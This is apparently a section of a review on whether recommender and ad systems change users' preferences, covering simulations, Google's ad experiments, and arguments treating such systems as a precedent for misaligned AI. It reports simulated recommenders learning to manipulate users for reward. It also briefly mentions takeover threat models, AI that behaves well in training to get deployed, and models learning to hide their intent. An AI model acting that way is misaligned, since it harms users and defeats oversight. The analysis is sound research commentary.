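The long-term recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, but users would have found its items worthless, or slightly worse, by their initial preferences. The short-sighted recommender moved people in the same direction, though less far. Adding the two measures to training prevented most of the harm and reduced the long-term recommender's engagement by 30%. This version was trained to increase those measures, so its good scores on them are unsurprising. The measures would also penalise some welcome changes, such as a new love of opera.

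Carroll and colleagues also trained a model on 7,500 sequences of past recommendations and choices to forecast how a new recommender would change people before anyone used it. When they trained recommenders on these forecasts alone, the version with the added measures still had a better combined score, 15.52 compared with 3.36. A company could try this with its own records, but it would have to assume how people's preferences lead to their choices, because it can observe only the choices.

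*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes a simulated political news recommender that made 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. One of the five users started with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing articles and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Based on research into polarisation, the simulation made users more likely to click on their own side's articles after seeing the other side's.

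The recommender used Q-learning, this time with later clicks included in its objective. It first tried different sources to find out which side a user was on. It then showed left-wing users mostly right-wing articles, although they rarely clicked on them, and in the second half of the session showed them the left-wing articles they had become more likely to click. It did the reverse to right-wing users. It served centrist users' existing preferences because changing them brought no gain in the simulation. The strategy also worked on users who had not appeared in training.

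Kasirzadeh and Evans define a system as exploiting "user tampering" if its recommendations differ from those the same training would have produced if recommendations could not affect users' preferences. Researchers can make that comparison in a simulation by switching the influence off, but not with real people.

A crude alternative that chose at random for the first ten recommendations, then kept to the source with the best click rate, got about as many clicks as the trained system. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly led to manipulation even though this much safer strategy was available. The result also suggests that a company could avoid this kind of manipulation without losing many clicks, if it knew to look for it.

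One possible remedy is to reward a system for the clicks that a fixed model of the user's original preferences would predict. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that such a system would serve people badly when they changed for their own reasons. Someone who developed an interest in politics would keep getting a feed with very little politics.

Like Williams and colleagues' experiments with language models, these simulations show that training can produce manipulation without anybody asking for it. But in both simulations, the researchers chose rules under which changing users would increase the system's reward. Simulated users also can't show how easily real people's preferences change, or whether a real system could detect the effect of changing them among everything else that influences clicks.

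Russell worked on the study by Carroll and colleagues, who acknowledge that the extent of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured". CITRIS, a University of California research institute, was less careful in its publicity. It announced that the study had "revealed that certain recommender systems try to manipulate user preferences", although the study had not tested any recommender that real people used.

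### Google's long-term experiments

The clearest measurements from a working ad system come from Google. People who keep seeing bad search ads learn to ignore them, which Google's researchers call "ads blindness". People who see good ones become "sighted", or more likely to click.

A short test can miss how ads change people's willingness to click. Suppose a search page shows two ads and people click on 3% of the ads they see, which gives 0.06 clicks per page. Adding two weaker ads lowers the rate to 2.5% but raises the total to 0.10 clicks per page, so the change looks like a success. If people then learn that the ads are rarely worth reading and the rate falls to 1.4%, the page gets only 0.056 clicks, fewer than it did with two ads.

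*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains how Google measured users' learning. For about three months, one group saw a changed version of the ads and another saw the usual one. Both groups then saw the same ads, so any remaining difference in how often they clicked had to come from what they had seen before.

To track the learning as it happened, Google also showed the changed version to a new random set of people each day, who otherwise saw the usual ads. Comparing them with the long-term group showed how much that group had learned. Changing the people every day also stops a new version from getting credit for changes it has caused in them, which is the idea behind context swapping.

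The ads changed people's behaviour. In ten tests that varied the number and ranking of ads, people's tendency to click moved gradually towards a new level. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) attributes this mainly to the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked, measured by the ads' relevance and the quality of the pages they linked to.

In 2011 Google changed its formula for ranking search ads to include the long-term effect of showing an ad on people's behaviour, which gave more weight to their satisfaction after a click. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business.

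A long-term objective therefore made this ad system better for its users, the opposite of what happened in the simulations. Google earned more in the long run by giving people good reasons to click. The same objective could favour manipulation in a system where making people angry or compulsive raised later clicks more than satisfying them did.

Google's experiments support only part of Russell's claim. They show that ads can change how real people respond to later ads, but the ads may have changed what people expected rather than what they wanted. Someone who has learned that Google's ads are useful may click on more of them while still wanting the same tent. Google's staff also measured the effect and chose the new objective themselves, whereas Russell's concern is that software will learn to change people without anyone intending it.

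### Looking for evidence in other systems

In a 2021 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, Zach Freitas-Groff asked whether anyone had evidence for Russell's claim. He accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would change preferences, but doubted that existing ones did. People are hard to change, so he expected any gain from making them predictable to be much smaller than the gain from showing them what they already liked. He also distinguished changing someone's preferences from giving her information. If YouTube introduces her to a new channel, she may click on that channel's next video without any change in her tastes.

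A commenter called reallyeli suggested a simpler explanation for what Russell had described. People click on extreme political posts, so a system that maximises clicks shows more of them. This may make people more extreme, but the system would have chosen the same posts even if people's views could not change. The same thing happens when a short-sighted system finds item B by accident.

Therefore, even if a feed shows people extreme posts and those people become more extreme, that is weak evidence for Russell's explanation. A system that gave up clicks now to get more later would be much stronger evidence. Reallyeli proposed testing for this by giving an algorithm a choice between a post that people were likely to click and a less popular one that polarised those who did click. Another commenter, SamClarke, argued that it didn't matter whether an algorithm radicalised people "intentionally"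 if changing them was a good way to meet its objective.

Some companies have used the kind of training that could produce such behaviour. A third commenter, Flodorner, pointed out that Facebook had experimented with reinforcement learning to decide when to send notifications. It was unclear whether the system had enough information about users to learn to change them, or whether a short-sighted method would have worked just as well.

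None of the replies included a direct test. Freitas-Groff proposed one that resembles Google's method. Researchers would give one group of people a recommender and another group none, then put both in the same environment and see whether the first group had become more predictable. He suspected they would find no effect.

Later research has not settled the question. *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) reports mixed evidence that recommenders trap people in narrow or increasingly extreme feeds. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) notes that findings often conflict on whether recommenders make people's choices more or less varied.

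Some newer work suggests that a system can serve people badly without changing their preferences. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that quick emotional reactions are more common and easier to predict than considered choices. A system that learns from clicks will therefore favour whatever provokes those reactions, even if it optimises only for the next click. The argument shares Russell's point about predictability but doesn't depend on his claim that algorithms change what people want. Lerman presents this as a research framework, without new data.

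Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, asks what users would have to do to get the feed they want. Suppose a woman wants calm music while she works, but she listens for 30 minutes when her favourite singer comes on and only 10 when calm music does. In Shirali's mathematical model, a system that maximises listening time will keep recommending the singer unless she refuses more than two thirds of the time. She enjoys the singer too, so refusing is worthwhile only if she looks far enough ahead. A "not now" button would make this easier, even if pressing it took a little effort.

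A large experiment in China shows how hard it is to distinguish a system that changes people from one that discovers what they already like. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. For a week in 2022, the platform tried to get people to go to bed by ranking certain short videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. In these videos, celebrities told viewers it was time to sleep. A random tenth of users were eligible for this boost, which stopped once a person had received one of the videos.

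The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. The campaign raised late-night use by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended. Luo and colleagues think the platform had been showing some people fewer celebrity videos than they would have liked. These viewers' responses to the sleep reminders revealed this, and the software then recommended more celebrity videos. It is as if the user's chance of clicking on item B had been 20% all along, but the system had estimated it at 8%.

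The reminders might also have created some of the new interest in celebrities. One way to find out would be to give both groups the same feed after the campaign, as Google did with its ads. If the people who had received the boost still watched more celebrity videos, their tastes had probably changed. If the difference disappeared, the campaign had changed only the information the software had about them.

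## Why these systems are cited as a precedent for goal-directed AI

Writers on AI cite commercial ad systems as a warning about goal-directed AI, meaning systems that choose actions by how well the results would serve an objective. Some are warning about flawed objectives, and others about the people who own the technology or the slowness of governments, so evidence for one warning may not support another. Nobody has shown that a commercial ad system learned by itself to change what people want, but most of these arguments do not depend on that.

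### Getting what can be measured

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano begins his main argument with an example from politics. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep those that work, or build a model that predicts Bob's behaviour and use it to find what would win his vote. Neither method will help Bob work out whether he should vote for Alice. No quick result shows whether advice on that was good, so his adviser has to understand the question.

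Christiano also argues that it is easier to reduce reported crimes than to prevent crime, and easier to raise people's reported satisfaction with life than to help them live well. Institutions already drift towards goals they can measure. He expects machine learning to make this worse, because software can try an enormous number of strategies as long as it has a score to increase. Companies would still use profit as a proxy for their value to customers, but would eventually earn it mostly by manipulating customers and capturing regulators.

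For a while, people would notice the failures, choose better proxies and ban the worst abuses. Christiano fears that these repairs would become too complicated for people to manage, and that people would hand the job to more software with its own easily measured objective. Everyone might never agree at any one time that something had gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer.

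Ad systems are good evidence of a gap between what people intend and the objective they specify. Clicks are a poor guide to sales, and even total sales don't reliably show how many sales an ad caused. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds that training may not produce a system that pursues even the specified objective. The experiments on ad systems do not test whether training gave the software some other goal.

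The later part of the story has much less support. When Google noticed that people were learning to ignore its search ads, it changed its ranking formula and its business improved as a result, so people could readily fix at least one such problem. Bob is also harder to influence than he seems. His vote is secret, so a campaign can't simply see what works on him and keep doing it. In the last two months of a general election, campaigns persuaded only about one in 800 of the people they contacted.

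### Human behaviour as something to optimise

In March 2018, days after the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke, François Chollet, then an AI engineer at Google, posted a widely shared Twitter thread about Facebook. According to Nautilus' *Is Facebook Really Scarier Than Google?* (2018), he worried less about privacy than about Facebook's use of information as "a psychological control vector".

Chollet's argument starts from the fact that Facebook can both observe what people do and choose what they see. A company that can do both can show people something, watch how they respond and adjust what it shows them until they behave as it wants. Ad delivery uses the same loop to get clicks. He wrote that if Facebook chose people's news for many years, it would be "in control of your political beliefs and your worldview".

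He said that almost none of this applied to his own employer. Fil Menczer, a computer scientist at Indiana University, told Nautilus that search engines also try to predict what people will find engaging.

 

The loop Chollet described exists and is good at finding what people will click on. The evidence that it controls beliefs is much weaker. When Meta removed political ads from people's feeds for six weeks, their opinions of the candidates did not detectably change, though that experiment can't settle a claim about the effects of an entire feed over many years. Chollet's scenario also requires someone at Facebook to decide which opinions people should hold, whereas Russell thought click-maximising software could change people without anyone intending it.

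The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci had made a related argument in her 2017 TED talk *We're Building a Dystopia Just to Make People Click on Ads*. She compares online ads to the sweets that supermarkets put beside the till at a child's eye level, an arrangement she calls a "persuasion architecture". A supermarket has room for only a few sweets and shows every customer the same ones, whereas software can build a different arrangement for each person and show it on a private screen.

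Tufekci's most troubling example is a system that sells trips to Las Vegas. It might find that people with bipolar disorder are easiest to sell to when they are about to become manic, since many of them overspend while manic. Nobody at the company would need to know about this pattern. When she described the idea to a group of computer scientists, one told her that he had predicted mania from social media posts before clinical symptoms appeared, and that this was why he couldn't publish the work.

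Tufekci is less afraid of what AI might do on its own than of powerful people using it to control everyone else. She cites a 2010 experiment in which Facebook showed an election-day message to 61 million Americans. Adding pictures of friends who had voted brought out 340,000 more voters, about one for every 180 people in the experiment. A platform that showed such a message only to one candidate's supporters could decide a close election, and outsiders might never find out.

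She concludes that either Facebook's ads don't work and the company is a giant con, or its influence is "of great concern". Experiments on ads suggest something in between. The median Facebook campaign raised the number of buyers by about 5%, which can be well worth paying for but is far from control. Her Las Vegas example is better supported, since Sky Betting and Gaming could profile a compulsive gambler without knowing that he was ill.

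### Companies as "slow AI"

The science fiction writer Charles Stross told a hackers' conference in Leipzig in December 2017 that artificial intelligence had existed for centuries, in the form of companies. His talk, *Dude, you broke the future!*, borrows the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and that would use up the solar system's metal to make them.

Stross argues that companies have many goals, such as making cars or selling life insurance, but all need revenue, because a company without it goes bust or gets bought. Revenue is therefore an instrumental goal, one that helps with almost any other goal. In his account, a company that lives on advertising gets its revenue by holding people's attention, and each person has only 168 hours a week to compete for. So the company learns as much as it can about each person and shows them whatever they will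 look at, including things that frighten or anger them.

Stross thinks regulators often fail to keep companies in check, either because people from the industry end up running the regulator or because the law arrives too late. His example of a late law is the EU's rule on cookie notices, which took effect in 2011, when websites could already track people without cookies.

Parts of Meta's record fit this description well. The company capped the revenue its staff could give up when acting against suspicious advertisers. The EU's ban on profiling minors for ads did not cover the influencers who now do much of the selling. But Google halved the number of ads on its mobile search pages, which a company pursuing only this quarter's revenue would not have done. Stross concedes that companies have several agendas at once, including those of their current bosses.

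He also overrates the technology, claiming that Cambridge Analytica could work out people's affiliations with "99.9% precision" from what they liked online. The model that Kosinski and colleagues built from Facebook Likes was far less accurate.

Ted Chiang, another science fiction writer, used the same comparison to dismiss fears of AI. He suggested that technology executives imagine a ruthless AI because their own companies are ruthless. Scott Alexander (2018) replied in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* that the analogy is a strange reason to dismiss the fear, since nobody would argue that fusion power plants are impossible because stars already run on fusion. If companies and future AI systems both pursue a goal that leaves out most of what people value, we should expect them to resemble each other. For example, Facebook's staff know that people enjoy spending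 time with friends offline, but nothing rewards the company for acting on this.

Alexander is right that the resemblance can't show AI to be safe. It is also limited evidence that AI is dangerous, as he partly admits when he warns against taking the comparison too far. A company is made of people, who can object to an order, resign or leak documents.

### Humanity's first contact with AI

Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns for technology to serve people better. In March 2023, they and the historian Yuval Noah Harari wrote *Yuval Harari on Threats to Humanity Posed by A.I.* for The New York Times. The essay contains the best-known version of the precedent argument: "Social media was the first contact between A.I. and humanity, and humanity lost."

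In their account, first contact was with software that chose what people saw, and second contact is with software that can create it. Raskin called the earlier kind "very unsophisticated" in an interview that Doug Belshaw discusses in *The death of consensus reality*. This strengthens the argument, because if society could not cope with a simple system, it will probably do worse with a powerful one. The essay therefore urged that the race to dominate the market "should not set the speed" at which companies deploy AI, as Fortune (2023) reported.

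The evidence on advertising supports the complaint about slowness. Facebook started correcting the skewed delivery of housing ads almost four years after researchers published proof of it. The claim that "humanity lost" is harder to defend, because many measured effects of ads are small and Europe has since passed laws that respond directly to what went wrong, although they came late and have gaps.

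Harris has also described social media's software as "a narrow misaligned AI that went rogue", according to a transcript from The Singju Post. The ad systems in this history did roughly what their owners built them to do, and their owners could change them, so "rogue" is the wrong word for them.

Carrigan (2023), in *Tristan Harris on the AI Dilemma*, objects that Harris and Raskin discuss a race between companies but not the political economy behind it. They have since said more about incentives. In a conversation published by the Center for Humane Technology, Harris points out that many AI companies are not yet profitable. He thinks they are racing for technological dominance, much as social media companies raced to dominate the market for attention.

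### Objections and replies

An ad auction predicts one person's response to one ad. It does not plan ahead or resist changes by engineers, so it provides little direct evidence about whether AI will escape human control.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a similar doubt about recommender systems when commenting on an Effective Altruism Forum post by Vendrov and Nixon. The post argues that these systems are a good place to practise aligning more powerful AI. In the comments, Vendrov and Nixon argued that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning could carry out complex new sequences of actions and constantly encountered new situations. Shah asked them how they knew this, because most systems trained this way seemed to him to repeat what had worked before.

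Shah also found the evidence of harm weak. Vendrov and Nixon later agreed and added a note to their post. They still think recommenders are useful for research, because billions of people give them feedback and powerful organisations constantly try to game them, conditions that no laboratory could reproduce. They also list false confidence as a risk, because methods that work on a video feed might fail on a much more capable system after people have learned to trust them.

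Christiano's argument about measurement does not require the software to plan anything. Companies that profit from a bad proxy, and officials whose success depends on it, can resist replacing it. Meta's reluctance to lose revenue from scammers is an example. But this is a familiar political problem, and voters, courts and journalists have ways of dealing with it. Ad systems are not evidence for Christiano's separate argument about systems that seek influence and behave well during training because good behaviour gets them deployed.

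Carl Shulman doubted that a world run on bad proxies would last. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to reverse manipulation such as Facebook's maximising of clicks. If they had lost the power to do that, they would soon lose nearly all control. Christiano accepted that the period of living with bad proxies could be brief.

The measured effects of ads are small, which weakens the claim that these systems control minds. Defenders of the precedent can reply that small effects add up across millions of people, but rival campaigns partly cancel each other out. They can also argue that conversations with language models are more persuasive than fixed messages, though a chatbot can persuade only people who are willing to talk to it.

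A better reply is that much of the harm never depended on persuasion. Facebook's software chose who saw each ad. It showed ads for lumber jobs mostly to white men, and its personalisation sent more scam ads to people who had clicked on one. This supports Christiano's argument about proxies more than Chollet's about control.

Perhaps the most serious objection is that these systems served their owners. If Meta's managers knew roughly how much scam ads earned and decided how much to spend on removing them, the lesson seems to be about greed and weak regulation rather than software with the wrong goals, and Tufekci would probably agree.

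The writer Cory Doctorow endorsed the idea that companies are "slow AIs" when he covered Stross's talk for Boing Boing (2017). But in a 2020 book on surveillance capitalism, he argued that the platforms' supposed power to control minds was mostly their own sales talk, a view close to Hwang's. He blamed the harm on monopoly, arguing that a dominant platform can spy on its users and ignore their complaints because they have nowhere else to go. His remedy was to break up the largest companies and make it easier for people to leave. He has also distanced himself from fears of AI itself, arguing in a Salon interview, *AI doomerism is misplaced* (2026), that AI's dominance is not inevitable.

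However, bad incentives and bad objectives can both be at work. Given a neutral instruction, Facebook's software showed lumber ads mostly to men, and managers left it alone. More competition might not help either. *Moloch's Bargain* found that models trained to beat a rival usually became less honest.

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to treating AI as a special case. They compare it to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades as people and institutions adapted. They consider catastrophic misalignment speculative, partly because a system would have to perform well in less important work before anyone trusted it with real power.

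The housing ads case could support either Narayanan and Kapoor or the people who worry about AI takeover. Researchers found the skew, the government took Meta to court, and the company built a correction that worked, all without any new theory of AI. But this took years, and the court's power to enforce the settlement has almost certainly expired. Testing a system before trusting it also protects people only from failures that matter to whoever runs the tests. Skewed delivery did Facebook little harm, so the company had little reason to look for it. Whether a four-year delay is tolerable depends on how much a system can do in that time, which is the main point the two sides disagree on.

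### Aligned with whom

Part of the argument is about the word "alignment". Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, point out that anyone who talks about "AI alignment" has to say what is being aligned and with what. They describe three common answers, and the table shows how each applies to ad systems.

| Meaning of alignment | A system is misaligned if | How ad systems do |
|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | It falls short of what its developers want it to do | Well at finding clicks and purchases, less well at finding people whom an ad would sway |
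| Social judiciousness | It creates, continues or worsens harmful trends in society | Badly in some cases, such as skewed job ads and scams |
| Takeover avoidance | It optimises for undesirable effects in the world, and people may be unable to stop it | No sign of failure, since their owners can change them or switch them off |

Jha and colleagues give the example of a recommender that reliably does its task of maximising clicks but harms society by causing addiction or polarisation. People may agree on every fact about such a system and still disagree about whether it is misaligned.

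None of these meanings quite covers serving the user. Vendrov and Nixon come closer when they ask what users would want if they had more information and more time to think. Suppose a woman buys a leaky tent after seeing an ad. Meta earns its fee, the shop makes a sale and society is largely unaffected, but the system has served her badly.

Stephen Wolfram, who founded a software company, raised this problem with a US Senate subcommittee. In *Testifying at the Senate about A.I.-Selected Content on the Internet*, he notes that the platforms' paying customers are advertisers, so the platforms must try to maximise advertising income. He proposed letting users choose an independent company to do the final ranking of what they see. The software would be just as capable, but it would have to meet the requirements of a company the user had picked. Wolfram accepts that some people would choose a company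 that showed them only views they already held.

Progress on one kind of alignment can set back another. Better predictions of who will buy serve Meta and its advertisers, including the dishonest ones. Vendrov and Nixon warn that a tool for reducing anger in a feed could also increase it. Jha and colleagues give an example from language models that can write out their reasoning before answering. Training a model to keep undesirable content out of that reasoning may please its users but also teach it "to hide its intent", which would make it harder to control.

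Evidence that people were losing control would be a case in which the owner of a system seriously tried to correct it and failed. Ad platforms have more often been slow to try. Meta reduced the racial skew in housing ads once a court settlement required it to.
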